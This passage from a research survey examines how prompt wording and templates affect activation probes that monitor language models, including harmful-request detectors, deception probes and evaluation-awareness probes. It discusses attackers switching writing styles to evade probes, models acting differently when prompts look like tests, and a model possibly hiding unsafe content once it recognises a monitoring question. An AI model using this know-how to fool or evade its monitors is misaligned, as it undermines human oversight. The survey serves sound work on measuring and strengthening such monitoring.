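Suppose that users write in k styles, that a share q₁ of their text is in style 1 (and so on), and that a probe scores S₁ on that style. An experimenter with one template per style can summarise the scores in three ways:

uniform average: (S₁ + … + Sₖ) / k

usage-weighted average: q₁S₁ + … + qₖSₖ

worst case: the smallest of S₁, …, Sₖ

If a classifier's AUROCs within five templates are 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95 and 0.60, the uniform average is 0.892. If 60% of users write in the style of the last template and 10% in the style of each of the others, the usage-weighted average is 0.746. A uniform average therefore reflects performance on real users only if each template represents an equal share of them, and experimenters rarely know the shares.

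The most useful summary of a probe's results across templates depends on who chooses the wording. Mizrahi and colleagues suggest that developers building a model into a specific product compare models on their best-performing instructions, while developers of the models themselves may care more about robustness across instructions. Similarly, a developer who controls the text around a user's message can pick the template on which a probe works best, but can't pick the user's own words. The weighted average matters most for ordinary users, but the worst case is more relevant for someone trying to evade the probe, who can try one style after another.

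An average of per-template AUROCs also leaves out comparisons between examples in different templates, which are the comparisons that a shift in scores between templates distorts. Detection and false-alarm rates at a fixed threshold don't have this problem, because their weighted averages are the actual rates across all traffic. The two rates need different weights, because detection depends on how people with harmful requests write and false alarms depend on how everyone else writes. Suppose a probe catches 95% of harmful requests in each of four styles and 40% in a fifth. If a tenth of harmful requests are in the fifth style, it catches 89.5% overall. If everyone with a harmful request switches to the fifth style, it catches only 40%, and the drop doesn't show up in the false-alarm rate because harmless traffic hasn't changed.

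No weighting can account for styles that are missing from the templates. If the templates represent 70% of harmful requests and the probe catches 95% of those, its overall detection rate could be anywhere from 66.5% to 96.5%.

### Prompts written by experts

Much of the available variety in prompts comes from people who study language models. In *PromptSource*, Bach, Sanh and colleagues (2022) describe a tool for writing prompts and a public collection of over 2,000 prompts for about 170 datasets. They encouraged contributors to write at least five prompts per dataset and to vary the wording. But each prompt had to state the task clearly enough for an adult without specialist knowledge to understand, and reviewers checked it before it was added. These rules make sense for training data, but they exclude the vague and incomplete requests that real users send. Some prompts also changed the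 task, for example by asking for a question that would fit a given answer, so a model's results can differ between prompts for reasons other than wording.

*Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, a paper submitted to a 2024 conference, compares instructions from models' training data with new ones. The researchers asked 36 graduate students in natural language processing to write instructions for over 80 benchmark tasks and collected 319. They tested both sets on five models from the Flan-T5, Alpaca and T0 families. Average accuracy was 2.2 to 5.6 points lower with the new instructions, depending on the model. The difference also varied by task. Alpaca-7B lost 15.7 points on tasks with several categories but only 2.2 on exam questions, and T0 did slightly better with the new instructions on two of the four groups of tasks.

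Familiar wording could even matter more than correct wording. On seven datasets, the largest Flan-T5 model did better on average with a familiar instruction for the wrong task than with a new instruction for the right one. This is a problem for anyone who takes test templates from a public collection, because the model may have trained on them, as the T0 models did on part of PromptSource. These results come from older models' answers rather than from probes, but they show that a template can be new to the classifier and still be unusually familiar to the underlying model.

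The students are also unrepresentative of users in general. All of them had some experience with instruction-tuned models and knew the benchmark tasks, and they were writing instructions for a test. Their wording probably varies less than that of people who have never thought about how a model works.

### Automatic paraphrases

Language models can produce far more variety with little effort. Mizrahi and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo write about 5,000 instruction templates for 25 tasks. A human annotator accepted 90% of the templates for one benchmark and 84% for the other. On 15 of the 25 tasks, at least one pair of acceptable templates produced mostly opposite rankings of the models. Even replacing one word, "excludes", with "lacks" lowered the performance of one Flan-T5 model by 28% on average and raised that of a larger one by 46%. Newer models are still sensitive to wording. In tests published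 in March 2026, changes that preserved the meaning lowered average benchmark performance by up to about 21%, and a single change altered the ranking of models in 63% of cases.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) ask in *Flaw or Artifact?* whether such results reflect a real weakness of the models or are largely an artefact. The way an experiment scores answers can contribute to these results. Mizrahi and colleagues counted an answer on the BIG-bench tasks as correct only if it matched the expected text exactly, so a template that led a model to phrase a correct answer differently would lower its score. A probe's score doesn't depend on how the answer is phrased, and Pecher and colleagues found that written answers varied far more between prompts than activations did. Large swings in a model's answers are therefore weak evidence that a probe will fail.

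Automatic paraphrases may not resemble what real users write, since the annotator checked only whether each template was a correct instruction for its task. Asking the same model for more paraphrases mainly adds more of that model's style.

In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) tried to bring paraphrases closer to real usage with a framework called AUGMENT. They specified five kinds of change: different prepositions, synonyms, a switch between active and passive voice, a more formal style, and African American English. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the paraphrases. Automatic filters then checked that each one made the requested change, kept the meaning and sounded natural. Human annotators assessed 4,452 paraphrases to test the filters.

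They tested the paraphrases on nine models, using one benchmark for social bias and one for general knowledge. The results averaged over all five kinds of paraphrase resembled those from unrestricted paraphrasing, but the averages hid opposite effects. Llama-3-8B's average accuracy on the bias benchmark changed by only −0.12%, but it rose by 1.92% with formal style and fell by 1.6% with synonyms. The largest effects were in single subjects. Changing the voice lowered Gemma-3-12B's accuracy in abstract algebra by nearly 12%.

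That last figure is doubtful. Human annotators agreed with only 43% of the paraphrases that the filter for voice changes accepted, compared with 93% for formal style. Many of those paraphrases may have altered something other than voice, including the meaning of a question.

Chataigner and colleagues took their rules from research on language because privacy restrictions make user data hard to obtain. The rules represent changes that some users plausibly make, and testing each rule separately can show which groups a classifier serves badly. These tests give the scores S₁ to Sₖ but not the weights q₁ to qₖ, because the rules don't indicate how often users write in each way.

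### Separating wording from chance

A difference between two templates may also be unrelated to wording. In a short project in 2026, researchers tested how rephrasing prompts affects alignment evaluations. They used GPT-4o-mini to write 26 variations of each starting prompt, with changes ranging from formatting to sentiment, and gave these to 14 models in three evaluations, covering honesty, attempts at persuasion, and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user).

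As a control, the researchers ran the original prompt 20 times, and they ran each rephrased prompt four times. A model's replies vary from run to run, so only changes larger than this variation count as evidence that wording has an effect. In the sycophancy evaluation, almost all models changed more when the prompt was rephrased than when it was repeated, but results from the other two evaluations were less clear. The researchers expected larger effects from deeper changes to the prompt and smaller effects on more capable models, but found neither pattern overall. Presenting a request as hypothetical did consistently increase sycophancy, though this arguably changes the request itself. Each evaluation used only two or three starting prompts, so the results may not hold for others.

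The right control for a probe depends on which text it reads. The activations for a fixed text are practically the same on every run, so a probe on the user's message needs no repeated runs. A probe on the model's reply does need them, because each run produces a new reply. In both cases, the choice of examples also adds chance differences, which researchers can measure with separate blocks of tasks like Noël's.

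### Imitations of users

A language model can play the user instead of rewording an instruction. Several comparisons with real people show that simulated users write too tidily. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) reports that simulated messages are wordier and easier to read than real ones, and contain fewer grammatical errors. In *TRACER* (2026), over 90% of the samples from three simulators were identifiable as simulated because they lacked human imperfections such as typing errors, fillers and unfinished sentences, compared with only 3% of those from a simulator trained to avoid the problem.

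Simulated users also tend to be more cooperative than real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes simulators that are uniformly polite and volunteer all the relevant information at the start. Customer-service agents completed 63.6% of their tasks with human users but up to 77.8% with simulated ones. Simulated messages can match real ones in length and still differ in other ways. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports that simulated and human users wrote about the same number of words per turn, but 39.2% of simulated turns contained polite phrases, compared with 19.9% of human turns.

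Even when a language model works from a real user message, its version tends to sound less like a user wrote it. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) compares 998 messages from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, with a language model's reconstructions of them. A judge model rated how closely each message resembled a user's writing, and the real messages averaged 4.07 out of 5 while the reconstructions averaged 2.94.

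This uniformity can make a probe look more general than it is. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) trained probes on Gemma-3-27B to detect high-stakes situations, harmful replies, and replies that follow the user's instruction. For each property, Checkervarty trained on one kind of conversation and tested on the others, first using conversations written by language models and then samples from existing datasets.

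| Property | AUROC on other kinds, generated conversations | AUROC on other kinds, dataset samples |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Harmful reply | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Reply follows the instruction | 0.80 | 0.59 |

*Medians reported by Checkervarty.*

The three properties rank in the same order in both columns, so generated conversations can show which probes transfer better. But they overstate how well each one transfers, by 0.11 to 0.21. A likely reason is that the kinds of conversation differ less when the same language model writes them all. A shortage of training examples is unlikely to explain the gap for the high-stakes probes, since their pool of dataset samples was about three times the size of a generated set (1,908 against 600).

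Language models imitate users better when trained on real messages. In 2026, researchers took opening messages from WildChat, had a language model briefly describe each one, and trained base models to turn the descriptions back into messages. They also tried giving a base model without this training many examples in its prompt. A judge comparing each imitation with its original had more trouble telling them apart than when an ordinary chat model wrote the imitation. All the generators did worse on requests to a coding agent, which are unlike most WildChat messages.

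The researchers then gave one of the generators to Petri, an automated auditor that plays the user in long simulated conversations to test a model's behaviour. They measured how often a judge considered the audit more realistic than a real conversation, so 50% would mean the judge couldn't tell them apart. The figure rose from 23% to 47% for the opening message but didn't improve for the whole audit.

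The judge's stated reasons explain why. They included unrealistic user behaviour in 21% of cases without the generator and in 7% with it. But they still often included a scenario that seemed designed to test harmful behaviour or a conversation that developed too neatly, and more realistic wording could fix neither problem.

Menon's *Measuring eval awareness* found that this measure of realism is unreliable. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, as in the Petri experiment, moving the simulated conversation from first to second place raised its success rate by 30 to 43 points. With Claude Opus 4.5, the effect was 7 to 9 points. When the judges rated each conversation separately, every simulated one scored below every real one. Menon tested whole conversations, so the order effect may differ for opening messages. Even so, the rise to 47% is at best weak evidence that the generated messages pass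 for real ones.

In a follow-up, Anthropic gave the auditor real system prompts, tool sets and codebases to draw on. This targets the setting of the conversation, which changing the wording alone does not affect.

### Real chat logs

Logs of real conversations come closest to a sample of users, but they cover only one service's users at one time. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) reports that user prompts change considerably over time, and that this affects models trained on earlier prompts. The study covers 81 models trained on a total of 4.68 million real prompts. A probe's score on last year's logs may therefore be out of date even if the sampling was perfect.

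Rare properties are a bigger obstacle. If one conversation in 10,000 contains a particular kind of harmful request, a random sample of 100,000 conversations contains about ten, and someone has to find and label them. Ten examples give only a very rough estimate of the detection rate. The same sample is more than large enough to estimate the false-alarm rate, because that requires only harmless text.

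Developers can therefore measure false alarms on real logs and detection on constructed examples. Tsatsos recommends measuring the false-positive rate on one's own data, after finding that probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. Such prompts are deliberately difficult, so the rate in ordinary traffic is probably much lower. The false-positive and detection rates are better reported separately, because a single AUROC computed from real negatives and constructed positives would again compare two sources with different formats.

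### Letting a probe judge realism

Another approach is to rewrite test prompts to look more like real use, as measured by a probe. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues, 2025) did this with 371 role-playing prompts, which cast the model as a character with a reason to lie. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote seven new versions of each prompt, and a probe on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct scored how much each version resembled real use. The researchers kept the highest-scoring version, or the original if no new version scored higher.

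The share of prompts above the probe's threshold rose from 14.8% to 26.4%, compared with 15.1% when the sentences were changed at random. When six models answered the selected prompts, deceptive answers fell by 25 percentage points on average, while honest answers and refusals each rose by about 13. Xiong and colleagues conclude that models behave differently when a prompt looks less like a test.

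The rise in the probe's score is weak evidence of greater realism, because the selection rule prevents the score from falling. If the seven versions differed only by random noise, the best would still score about 1.35 standard deviations above their average. A fairer control would be the best-scoring of seven random rewrites.

The score may also partly reflect format. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) introduced the probe in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. They noticed that prompts the probe classified as tests often had more structure, and that it mistook users' maths questions for benchmark items. Xiong and colleagues drew on these observations when they asked Claude for shorter prompts without lists, labels or other formatting. The probe averages its scores over all tokens, so removing formatting can change the result even if the remaining words score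 the same as before.

Other evidence suggests that the probe detects more than format. Each of its training examples contains a question about whether the model is being tested, and the two versions of each example differ only in the letter of the answer. The training data therefore lack the contrast between benchmark and chat layout that confounded Devbunova's standard probe. On a set of test and real-use prompts, the probe had an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for the number of special characters. However, a classifier that combined several layout features might do better than these single-feature baselines. Running the probe on Devbunova's user requests in benchmark layout would be a more direct test.

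A simpler explanation for the change in the models' answers may be that the new prompts make a different request. In the examples that Xiong and colleagues give, the original prompt tells the model to play an employee with something to hide and to answer a manager's question. In the new version, a user admits the misconduct and asks what to say. A model could reasonably refuse to help someone deceive more often than it refuses to act a part, even if it has no view on whether it is being tested. Llama-3.3-70B refused none of the original prompts and 83 of the new ones.

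Results from other audits are also mixed. *Improving audit realism with inference time compute* reports that reducing evaluation awareness is associated with more misaligned behaviour in Claude models but less concerning behaviour in some other models.

Choosing templates by a probe's score makes a classifier test partly circular. The procedure favours text that the probe already classifies as real use, so it tends to leave out realistic prompts that the probe misclassifies. Another probe on the same model may well make similar errors, and the test would then miss those too.

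### What a template leaves out

A template changes only the words around an example, so varying it misses many differences between test data and real use, including what people want. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* reports that real users most often look for information or ask for content, while simulated users often ask for methods or analysis. A test built on requests that few people make will still represent few people, even if each request is worded twenty ways.

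Templated prompts usually lack typing errors because experimenters write clean templates and insert clean examples. Typing errors are easy to add, but a lower score may then reflect a harder example as well as a new style, as with Haller and colleagues' altered statements.

A template that adds a sentence to a short request gives little evidence of how a classifier handles a request in the middle of a long report, where a probe that averages over all tokens may lose the signal. Conversations with several turns are even harder to imitate because real users often reveal what they want gradually, so the whole request may not appear in any single message. User templates also can't represent the text that comes in when a user attaches a document or lets an agent read web pages. Most of that text comes from someone other than the user, and an attacker may have written part of it.

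### A test on prompts from red-teamers

Few studies test probes on prompts that people wrote with a real aim in mind. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, Anthropic, 2025) tested whether probes could detect requests for help with biological weapons with little compute. The team trained the probes on about 70,000 prompts, half of them harmful. Claude models wrote all of the prompts, and the team automatically varied the language and form of many of them.

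About 4,000 of the harmful test prompts were synthetic, with some kinds of variation absent from training. The other 2,500 came from external red-teamers who had succeeded in getting harmful answers from a different, protected model. The harmless test prompts included many borderline ones. The metric was a version of AUROC that covers only false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10% and gives extra weight to the lowest, since a monitor that often flags harmless requests is of little use.

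Cunningham and colleagues compared the probes with separate classifiers, which they made by fine-tuning smaller language models on the same data:

| Classifier | Approximate extra computation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the average activation | 0.1% | Worse than the smallest separate classifier |
| Probe on a running average of token scores, keeping the highest value | 0.1% | Between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
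| Probe on the last token of an added question about harm | 3% | Between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
| Separate classifiers | 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% | Larger ones generally did better |

*Extra computation as a share of the main model's. The figures for the first two probes are illustrative, because the true costs are confidential.*

This is encouraging for synthetic training data, since two probes that need very little compute did well on a test set that was over a third human-written. But Cunningham and colleagues give only combined scores, so the probes' performance on the human-written prompts is unknown. If a probe caught 80% of all 6,500 harmful prompts, it could have caught every synthetic one but only 48% of those written by red-teamers. This is worth checking because, in Bricken and colleagues' experiments, the pooling rule that did better on synthetic prompts did worse on human ones.

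The red-teamers are also an unusual population because they were attacking other Claude models and knew nothing about these probes, so they had no reason to look for wording that the probes would miss. Cunningham and colleagues warn that probes might be less robust than separate classifiers to people who target them directly, and call for testing this before anyone relies on probes. In terms of the three summaries, their result is closer to an average over past attacks than to a worst case.

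## Training on many templates or standardising the input

No set of templates covers every way users write, so developers also try to make probes less dependent on wording and layout. They can train a probe on many templates, correct the activations for each template's average effect, end every input with the same question, or train a separate probe for each format. Which method helps depends on whether the template shifts the probe's scores or rotates the direction that encodes the label.

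### What each remedy can correct

In the earlier notation, a shift moves all scores by δ, and a rotation reduces κ, which is half the distance between the two classes' average scores.

| Remedy | Effect on a shift | Effect on a rotation | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on many templates | Reduces shifts like those in the training data | Finds a compromise direction, if one exists | Labelled examples of both classes in every template |
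| Subtracting each template's mean activation | Removes it | None | Unlabelled examples with a known template and a stable class balance |
| Ending every input with the same question | May reduce it | May reduce it | Extra computation for every text |
| Training a separate probe for each format | Removes it | Removes it | Labelled examples in every format and a way to recognise the format |

If the training examples come from several templates, each with both classes, the differences between templates appear within each class. A direction that is sensitive to these differences causes errors in training, so a supervised method can learn one that is less sensitive to them.

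How far training on several templates tilts the probe's direction depends on the training method. Suppose the label vector is (2, 0) in both templates, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and template B moves every activation by (3, 4). A probe trained only on template A has the direction (1, 0), so its scores shift by 3 on template B and its accuracy there is 58%. Linear discriminant analysis multiplies the difference of class means by the inverse of the within-class covariance. Trained on equal numbers of examples from both templates, it gives a direction of about (0.86, −0.51). This reduces the shift between templates to 0.51 and κ only from 2 to 1.71, and accuracy is 95% on both templates.

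The plain difference of class means benefits much less. If both templates have the same class balance, their midpoints cancel in the subtraction and the direction is still (1, 0). Only the threshold changes. It moves to halfway between the templates, which gives 85% accuracy on each. If one template has a higher proportion of positive examples than the other, the midpoints no longer cancel, and the template becomes a surface cue.

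When the label vectors differ between templates, training on a mix of templates gives a compromise direction. For two label vectors of length 2 at right angles, the average direction is at 45 degrees to each, which leaves κ at 1.41 and AUROC at 0.977 in both templates. If the two vectors point in opposite directions, no single direction works for both. Mixing protects against a new template only if that template's effects resemble those in the training data.

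Subtracting the template's mean activation removes δ completely when half the examples are positive. If the share of positives is π, the subtraction leaves every score too high by (1 − 2π)κ. With κ = 2 and 10% positives, the average negative example scores −0.4 instead of −2, and the probe flags about a third of the negatives instead of 2%. If harmful requests are extremely rare, the average negative scores almost 0, so the probe flags about half of harmless requests. A developer can choose a new threshold to correct for this, but it will be wrong again if the class balance changes.

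Subtracting each template's mean does not change AUROC within a template, so it cannot correct a rotation. It also requires knowing which template each text uses, so it suits layouts that software adds, such as chat markup, better than users' own wording. If the template changes the model's behaviour as well as its activations, as rephrasing may have done in the experiment by Heo and colleagues, the subtraction also removes part of the signal.

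Separate probes can handle even opposite label vectors, because each has its own direction and threshold. But they require a way to choose the right probe for each text. This is easy when the format depends on the text's source, such as a tool or a user. Free text requires another classifier to choose the probe, and each of its mistakes sends a text to the wrong one.

### Mixed templates and the "quirky" models

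*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) includes an early comparison of single, mixed and standardised templates. They wanted to know whether a probe can recover what a model knows when the model answers incorrectly. To create such cases, they fine-tuned each of eight base models from the Pythia, Llama-2 and Mistral families on twelve datasets with two possible answers per question.

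The training labels were correct when the prompt contained the name Alice and systematically wrong when it contained the name Bob. In the addition dataset, Bob accepts a sum as correct only if its first digit is one too high. In the hardest test, a probe was trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's examples, then tested on whether its outputs matched the correct labels for the hardest quarter of Bob's. A probe that had learned to predict the model's answer would reproduce Bob's errors.

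Mallen and colleagues report the result as the performance gap recovered:

(AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained on Bob's labels in Bob's prompts, and the ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts. A probe that scores 1 therefore matches the ceiling, and one that scores 0 does no better than a probe that learned Bob's answers.

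Three template set-ups were compared on Mistral 7B. The single set-up uses one template per dataset. The mixture set-up randomly assigns each example one of at least ten templates that differ in syntax, style and context. The standardised set-up also varies the text, often with irrelevant details, but puts it in a fixed frame that marks the statement and ends with "Is the statement factually correct?"

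Five of the probing methods use labels. The other two, CCS and CRC, are unsupervised and look for structure in contrast pairs, which are two copies of a prompt with opposite answers added. Two of the supervised methods also use contrast pairs.

| Method | Uses labels | Single | Mixture | Standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Difference of class means | Yes | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
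| Linear discriminant analysis | Yes | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | Yes | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Difference of class means on contrast pairs | Yes | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| CCS | No | 0.67 | −0.01 | 0.52 |
| CCS, trained on all examples | No | 0.23 | −0.05 | 0.39 |
| CRC | No | 0.59 | 0.06 | 0.64 |
| CRC, trained on all examples | No | 0.35 | −0.05 | 0.67 |
| Average | | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.61 |

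*Performance gap recovered on Mistral 7B, from Mallen and colleagues.*

Mallen and colleagues conclude that mixing templates makes the truth harder to extract with a linear probe, and that the standard frame lessens this effect. The averages in the bottom row support that conclusion, but almost all of the drop comes from the unsupervised methods. Their average falls from 0.46 to −0.01 under the mixture, while the supervised average falls only from 0.76 to 0.74. Logistic regression on the prompt improves from 0.63 to 0.70. Its AUROC rises from about 0.81 to 0.82, while that of CCS falls from about 0.82 to 0.56.

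The standard frame helped the unsupervised methods but lowered the supervised average to 0.65. The largest drops were for linear discriminant analysis (0.70 to 0.48) and logistic regression on contrast pairs (0.87 to 0.65). Mallen and colleagues don't explain this, and these results come from a single base model, so the effect may not be general.

These experiments are weaker evidence about today's monitors than the table might suggest. Each model was fine-tuned to answer one narrow kind of question, and none was a chat model. Training and test examples also used the same pool of templates, so the results indicate whether a probe can find the truth in text with mixed templates, but not whether training on a mixture helps with an unseen template.

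### Why template variation can capture an unsupervised probe

CCS, or contrast-consistent search, comes from *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). It trains a linear probe on pairs such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻), without saying which is correct. If p is the probe's output, training minimises the sum over all pairs of

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

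The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second is small when either probability is close to 0, so minimising it stops the probe from assigning 0.5 to everything.

Many features other than truth also satisfy both conditions. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can reach the lowest possible loss. If h is 1 for questions with the feature and 0 for the rest, a probe that outputs h for the "Yes" version and 1 − h for the "No" version has zero loss. The loss alone therefore gives no reason to expect the probe to track truth, though the proof doesn't show that a linear probe can represent every such feature or that training will find it.

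The experiments tested which feature CCS finds in practice. They gave the language model Chinchilla-70B film reviews in a standard sentiment template, with either "Banana" or "Shed" added at random to the end of each prompt. The unsupervised methods classified sentiment well with the standard template alone, but adding the random words reduced their accuracy to 50%. Principal component analysis and k-means clustering mostly separated "Banana" from "Shed" instead. CCS gave mixed results over 50 random starting points, but a substantial number of the probes distinguished the two words perfectly.

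Farquhar and colleagues found a similar effect with a more natural addition, a sentence in which a character called Alice gives a randomly chosen opinion of each review. The unsupervised probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In T5-FLAN-XXL, an instruction-tuned model, they had to repeat the opinion several times to get an equally clear result. Plots of Chinchilla's activations still showed some separation by sentiment, so that information was still present but less prominent than Alice's opinion.

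"Banana" and "Shed" are in effect two templates, which may explain why CCS collapsed in the quirky models. This is an inference, because Mallen and colleagues did not report what CCS had learned from the mixture. Both groups first remove the average difference between the two answer words, since a probe could otherwise just detect which word the text ends with. Farquhar and colleagues subtract the mean activation of the "Yes" versions and of the "No" versions separately, then divide by the standard deviation. Mallen and colleagues use a method that removes all linear information about the answer word.

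If these corrections pool all templates, they remove only the average effect of the answer word. Suppose that "True" moves activations further in one template than in another. After the correction, the first template's "True" versions lie on one side of zero and its "False" versions on the other, with the sides reversed for the second template. A probe along this direction gives opposite outputs for the two members of each pair, as CCS requires, but its outputs depend on which template was used. Correcting each template separately would remove this cue. A supervised probe is less vulnerable because the template doesn't predict its labels.

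An unsupervised probe trained on one template can't separate the data by template, because the template never varies. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* reports that CCS often did well across all of a dataset's prompts after training on few examples with a single prompt. However, Farquhar and colleagues found that even unimportant details of the prompt changed what the unsupervised methods detected, and they see no principled reason to prefer one prompt to another. They also tried several templates at once, but this did not systematically improve the methods.

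### Ending every input with the same question

In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) tested a supervised version of the fixed closing question, which they call prompted probing. They tested it on a version of GPT-4o with four tasks: detecting harassment, detecting violence, recognising incorrect answers to factual questions, and classifying the sentiment of film reviews.

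The passages for the harassment and violence tasks came in several formats, including plain text, whole conversations and conversation fragments. Tillman and Mossing converted the conversations into plain text, with the words "User:" and "Assistant:" in place of chat markup. They put each passage into a single user message, followed by an instruction and a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?". They then applied a logistic regression probe at the last token of the prompt. Every input therefore had the same markup and final tokens, though the passages still differed in wording, language and length.

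The comparison was an ordinary probe that read the last token of conversations with their original markup and no added question. The prompted probe was better, especially with few training examples, and was broadly the most data-efficient method Tillman and Mossing tested. With more data, probes that used sparse autoencoder features and took the maximum over tokens were about as good. Tillman and Mossing suggest that the question causes the model to gather the relevant information at the last token. Uniform markup could also explain part of the improvement, because they changed the markup and added the question at the same time.

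The paper tests generalisation on the harassment and violence tasks, once from English to other languages and once between single messages and conversations. (Its text and figure caption are inconsistent about which format the training data used.) In all four comparisons, the prompted probe did at least as well on the new kind of data as an ordinary probe with the same score on the original kind. The probes on autoencoder features did worse than an ordinary probe in two of the four. Prompted probing had a clearer advantage when the language changed, while all methods performed more similarly when the format changed. These results are encouraging, but they are limited evidence about template mismatch because they cover only one change of format.

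Different comparisons may explain the apparent conflict with Mallen and colleagues' results, where the standard frame lowered the average of the supervised probes. Tillman and Mossing compared a closing question with no question, while Mallen and colleagues' single templates already asked for a judgement or led up to one, so adding another question could bring little benefit. Mallen and colleagues' models had also learned to give false answers in Bob's prompts, so the tokens where an answer is due may be a poor place to look for the truth.

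The added question takes extra computation because the model has to process the reformatted passage again. If the category name comes before the passage, the model has to do this separately for each category. For a 2,000-token passage and five categories, each with 30 tokens of added text, that comes to 10,150 tokens. If all the added text comes after the passage, the model can process the passage once and reuse the result, for a total of 2,150 tokens. Tillman and Mossing found that putting the text after the passage worked almost as well. Cunningham and colleagues' probe on an added question needed only about 3% extra computation, presumably because it reused the model's computation on the original conversation and didn't reformat it.

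The training data must contain the same closing question as the test inputs, since Poulis and colleagues found that an answer cue rotates the probe direction. Developers can easily ensure this because users don't control the question. Tillman and Mossing warn that a model with a reason to hide unsafe text might recognise the question as a sign of monitoring and conceal the information the probe is meant to detect. An ordinary probe can't trigger this because it adds nothing to the input. Tillman and Mossing don't think such concealment is a problem yet, because prompted probes were good at detecting the model's own incorrect answers.

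### Choosing the training instruction or matching the probe to the case

Some probes are trained with an instruction that never appears when the probe is used, so the developer can choose it freely. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, studied this choice for deception probes on Gemma 2 9B. Each training example is a factual statement in the assistant's turn, after a system prompt that asks for either honesty or deception. The standard prompts are "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world" and the same sentence with "deceptive". The probe averages activations over all but the last five tokens of the statement and learns to tell which prompt came before the statement.

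Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different system prompts, sets of facts, layers and choices of tokens. The system prompts accounted for 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, the layer for 2.7%, the facts for 2.5% and the choice of tokens for 0.6%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the system prompts accounted for 71.0%. These percentages depend on how much the options tested for each factor differ. The experiment included only three layers and one style of training data, short factual statements, so it doesn't show that layers and training data are generally unimportant.

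They also wrote 16 pairs of prompts for specific types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure, and others that varied the wording of the request for honesty or deception. They tested the resulting probes on ten datasets of honest and deceptive responses.

| How the training prompts were chosen | Mean AUROC | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompts | 0.689 | |
| One pair for all datasets, chosen on validation data | 0.721 | +0.032 |
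| Best deception type for each dataset, chosen in hindsight | 0.797 | +0.108 |

*Results from Natarajan and colleagues.*

A developer who needs one probe for everything could expect a gain of about 0.032, though this may be slightly too high because the validation examples came from three of the ten test datasets. The gain of 0.108 requires knowing in advance which probe will do best on each dataset. Chance also inflates it, since the highest of 16 noisy scores tends to be too high.

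Natarajan and colleagues tested how much of the difference between probes was due to chance by choosing the best probe on half of each dataset and ranking all 16 on the other half. The chosen probe came first 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance, so the differences are partly real. Their size varied widely between datasets. On one dataset from the honesty benchmark MASK, the probe for lying under pressure raised AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697. On a dataset where the standard probe already scored 0.984, the best alternative scored 0.985.

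It is less clear that a developer can pick the right probe from a description of the threat. Natarajan and colleagues generated a test set for each of the 16 types of deception. The probe for the matching type beat the standard probe on 12 of these sets, but it was among the best three on only 8, compared with about 3 expected by chance. They conclude that the hindsight result is achievable when the type of deception is known in advance. The experiment supports only the weaker claim that matching usually helps but often doesn't identify the best probe.

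All of these probes also scored far below probes trained on part of each test dataset, which scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. Some of that gap may come from surface cues in the datasets, but it suggests that choosing a better instruction recovers only part of the loss in transfer.

Separate probes for different formats raise the same problem as this experiment's probes for different types of deception, which is how to choose between them. Running every probe and flagging a text if any probe flags it avoids the choice. If 16 probes each flagged 1% of harmless texts independently, together they would flag 15%. The real figure would be lower because many of the probes give similar scores. In the most closely related group, the scores of six probes had correlations of 0.84 to 0.97 with one another, so running all six would detect little more than running one.

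### Fine-tuned models and answer formats

Unlike a linear probe, fine-tuning can in principle align the label vectors of different templates. But results on whether fine-tuned models transfer between templates seem to conflict.

In *Toward the Evaluation of Large Language Models Considering Score Variance*, Sakai, Nohejl and colleagues (2024) found that models fine-tuned on one template can perform much worse on others. They fine-tuned four 7-billion-parameter models on Japanese language tasks with a single template and tested them on 8 to 18 templates per task. On logical inference and commonsense questions, accuracy varied greatly depending on whether the template asked for a letter or a number. Some templates also lowered scores on grammaticality and sentence-similarity judgements.

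Much of this variation seems to come from models failing to answer in the requested format. When Sakai and colleagues restricted the output to permitted answers, such as the digits 0 to 2, results became more stable for some models and tasks. They conclude that the models could respond to the questions but did not follow the format. Since the restriction didn't help in every case, format may not explain all the variation.

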